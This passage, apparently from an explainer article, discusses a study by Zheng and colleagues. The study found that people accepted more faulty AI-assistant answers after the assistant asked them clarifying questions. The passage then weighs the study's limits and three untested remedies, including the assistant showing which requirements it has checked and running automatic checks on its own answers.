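When errors had little to do with the questions, people accepted them only slightly more often than the 39% rate among people who got no questions, so most of the increase came from decisions the assistant had asked about. People who had chosen to install the lock themselves may have looked for that choice in the answer, found it and moved on without checking the delivery date.

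This could happen with "old reports" too. If every file on the agent's list has a newer version, the user can see that the agent understood "old", but may also assume, without confirmation, that it followed their other instructions.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The exchange itself may make a decision feel settled, much as an "okay" does between people. Or people may look less closely at an answer that fits their preferences, whoever brought those preferences up. The experiment can't separate the two, because the assistant always used people's answers to its questions. A third group could help if they stated the same preferences in their first message and got equally tailored answers without being asked any questions. If they accepted as many faulty answers as the group that was asked questions, the tailoring would be the more likely cause.

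The experiment also fixed the number of errors in advance, so questions could not prevent any, as they often would in real use. At face value, the acceptance rates of 39% without questions and 52% with them mean that questions would have to reduce the share of faulty answers by a quarter for people to accept no more of them than before. For example, people would accept about eight faulty answers if 20 in 100 were faulty without questions, and about the same number if 15 in 100 were faulty with them. If fewer than 15 were faulty, questions would reduce the number of accepted errors as well as improve the answers.

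That threshold will vary with the task and the kind of error. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a statement that contradicted its source. The main experiment therefore left out factual errors, so it doesn't show how questions affect the detection of errors that are already hard to see. Participants also faced no consequences for a bad choice, whereas someone about to pay for a lock may check more carefully.

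### Possible remedies

Zheng and colleagues suggest three ways to keep people checking the assistant's answers, but didn't test any of them. The assistant could show which requirements it has checked and which parts of the answer rest on assumptions. It could run extra checks on the parts it asked about, where people are likely to look less closely. Or it could ask the user to compare the answer with their requirements before accepting it.

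Zheng and colleagues cite related experiments in which making people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance, although people liked these systems less. Other studies found that people judged flawed claims better when an AI asked them questions about its reasoning, and rejected more wrong answers when they could see sources. None of these studies tested people who had just answered clarifying questions. Sources may also help little in this setting, since people in Zheng and colleagues' study could open one for every paragraph, and the sources agreed with the faulty paragraphs.

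A display of what the agent has checked could mislead the user if it is too general. A tick next to "installation" might persuade them that both the method and the date are right. A message such as "You chose to install it yourself. Delivery takes two weeks, and you need it within one" shows them that it would arrive too late. For the reports, the agent could write "All 14 files have newer versions. Two are in the audit folder, which you asked me to leave alone."

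Automatic checking is the most promising of the three remedies because an agent that can write those sentences can usually fix the problem before showing the result. The user doesn't have to do anything more, and software can easily compare dates and folders. Checking works less well for the meanings of words. If the agent has misunderstood "old", it will probably check the list against the same misunderstanding and find nothing wrong.
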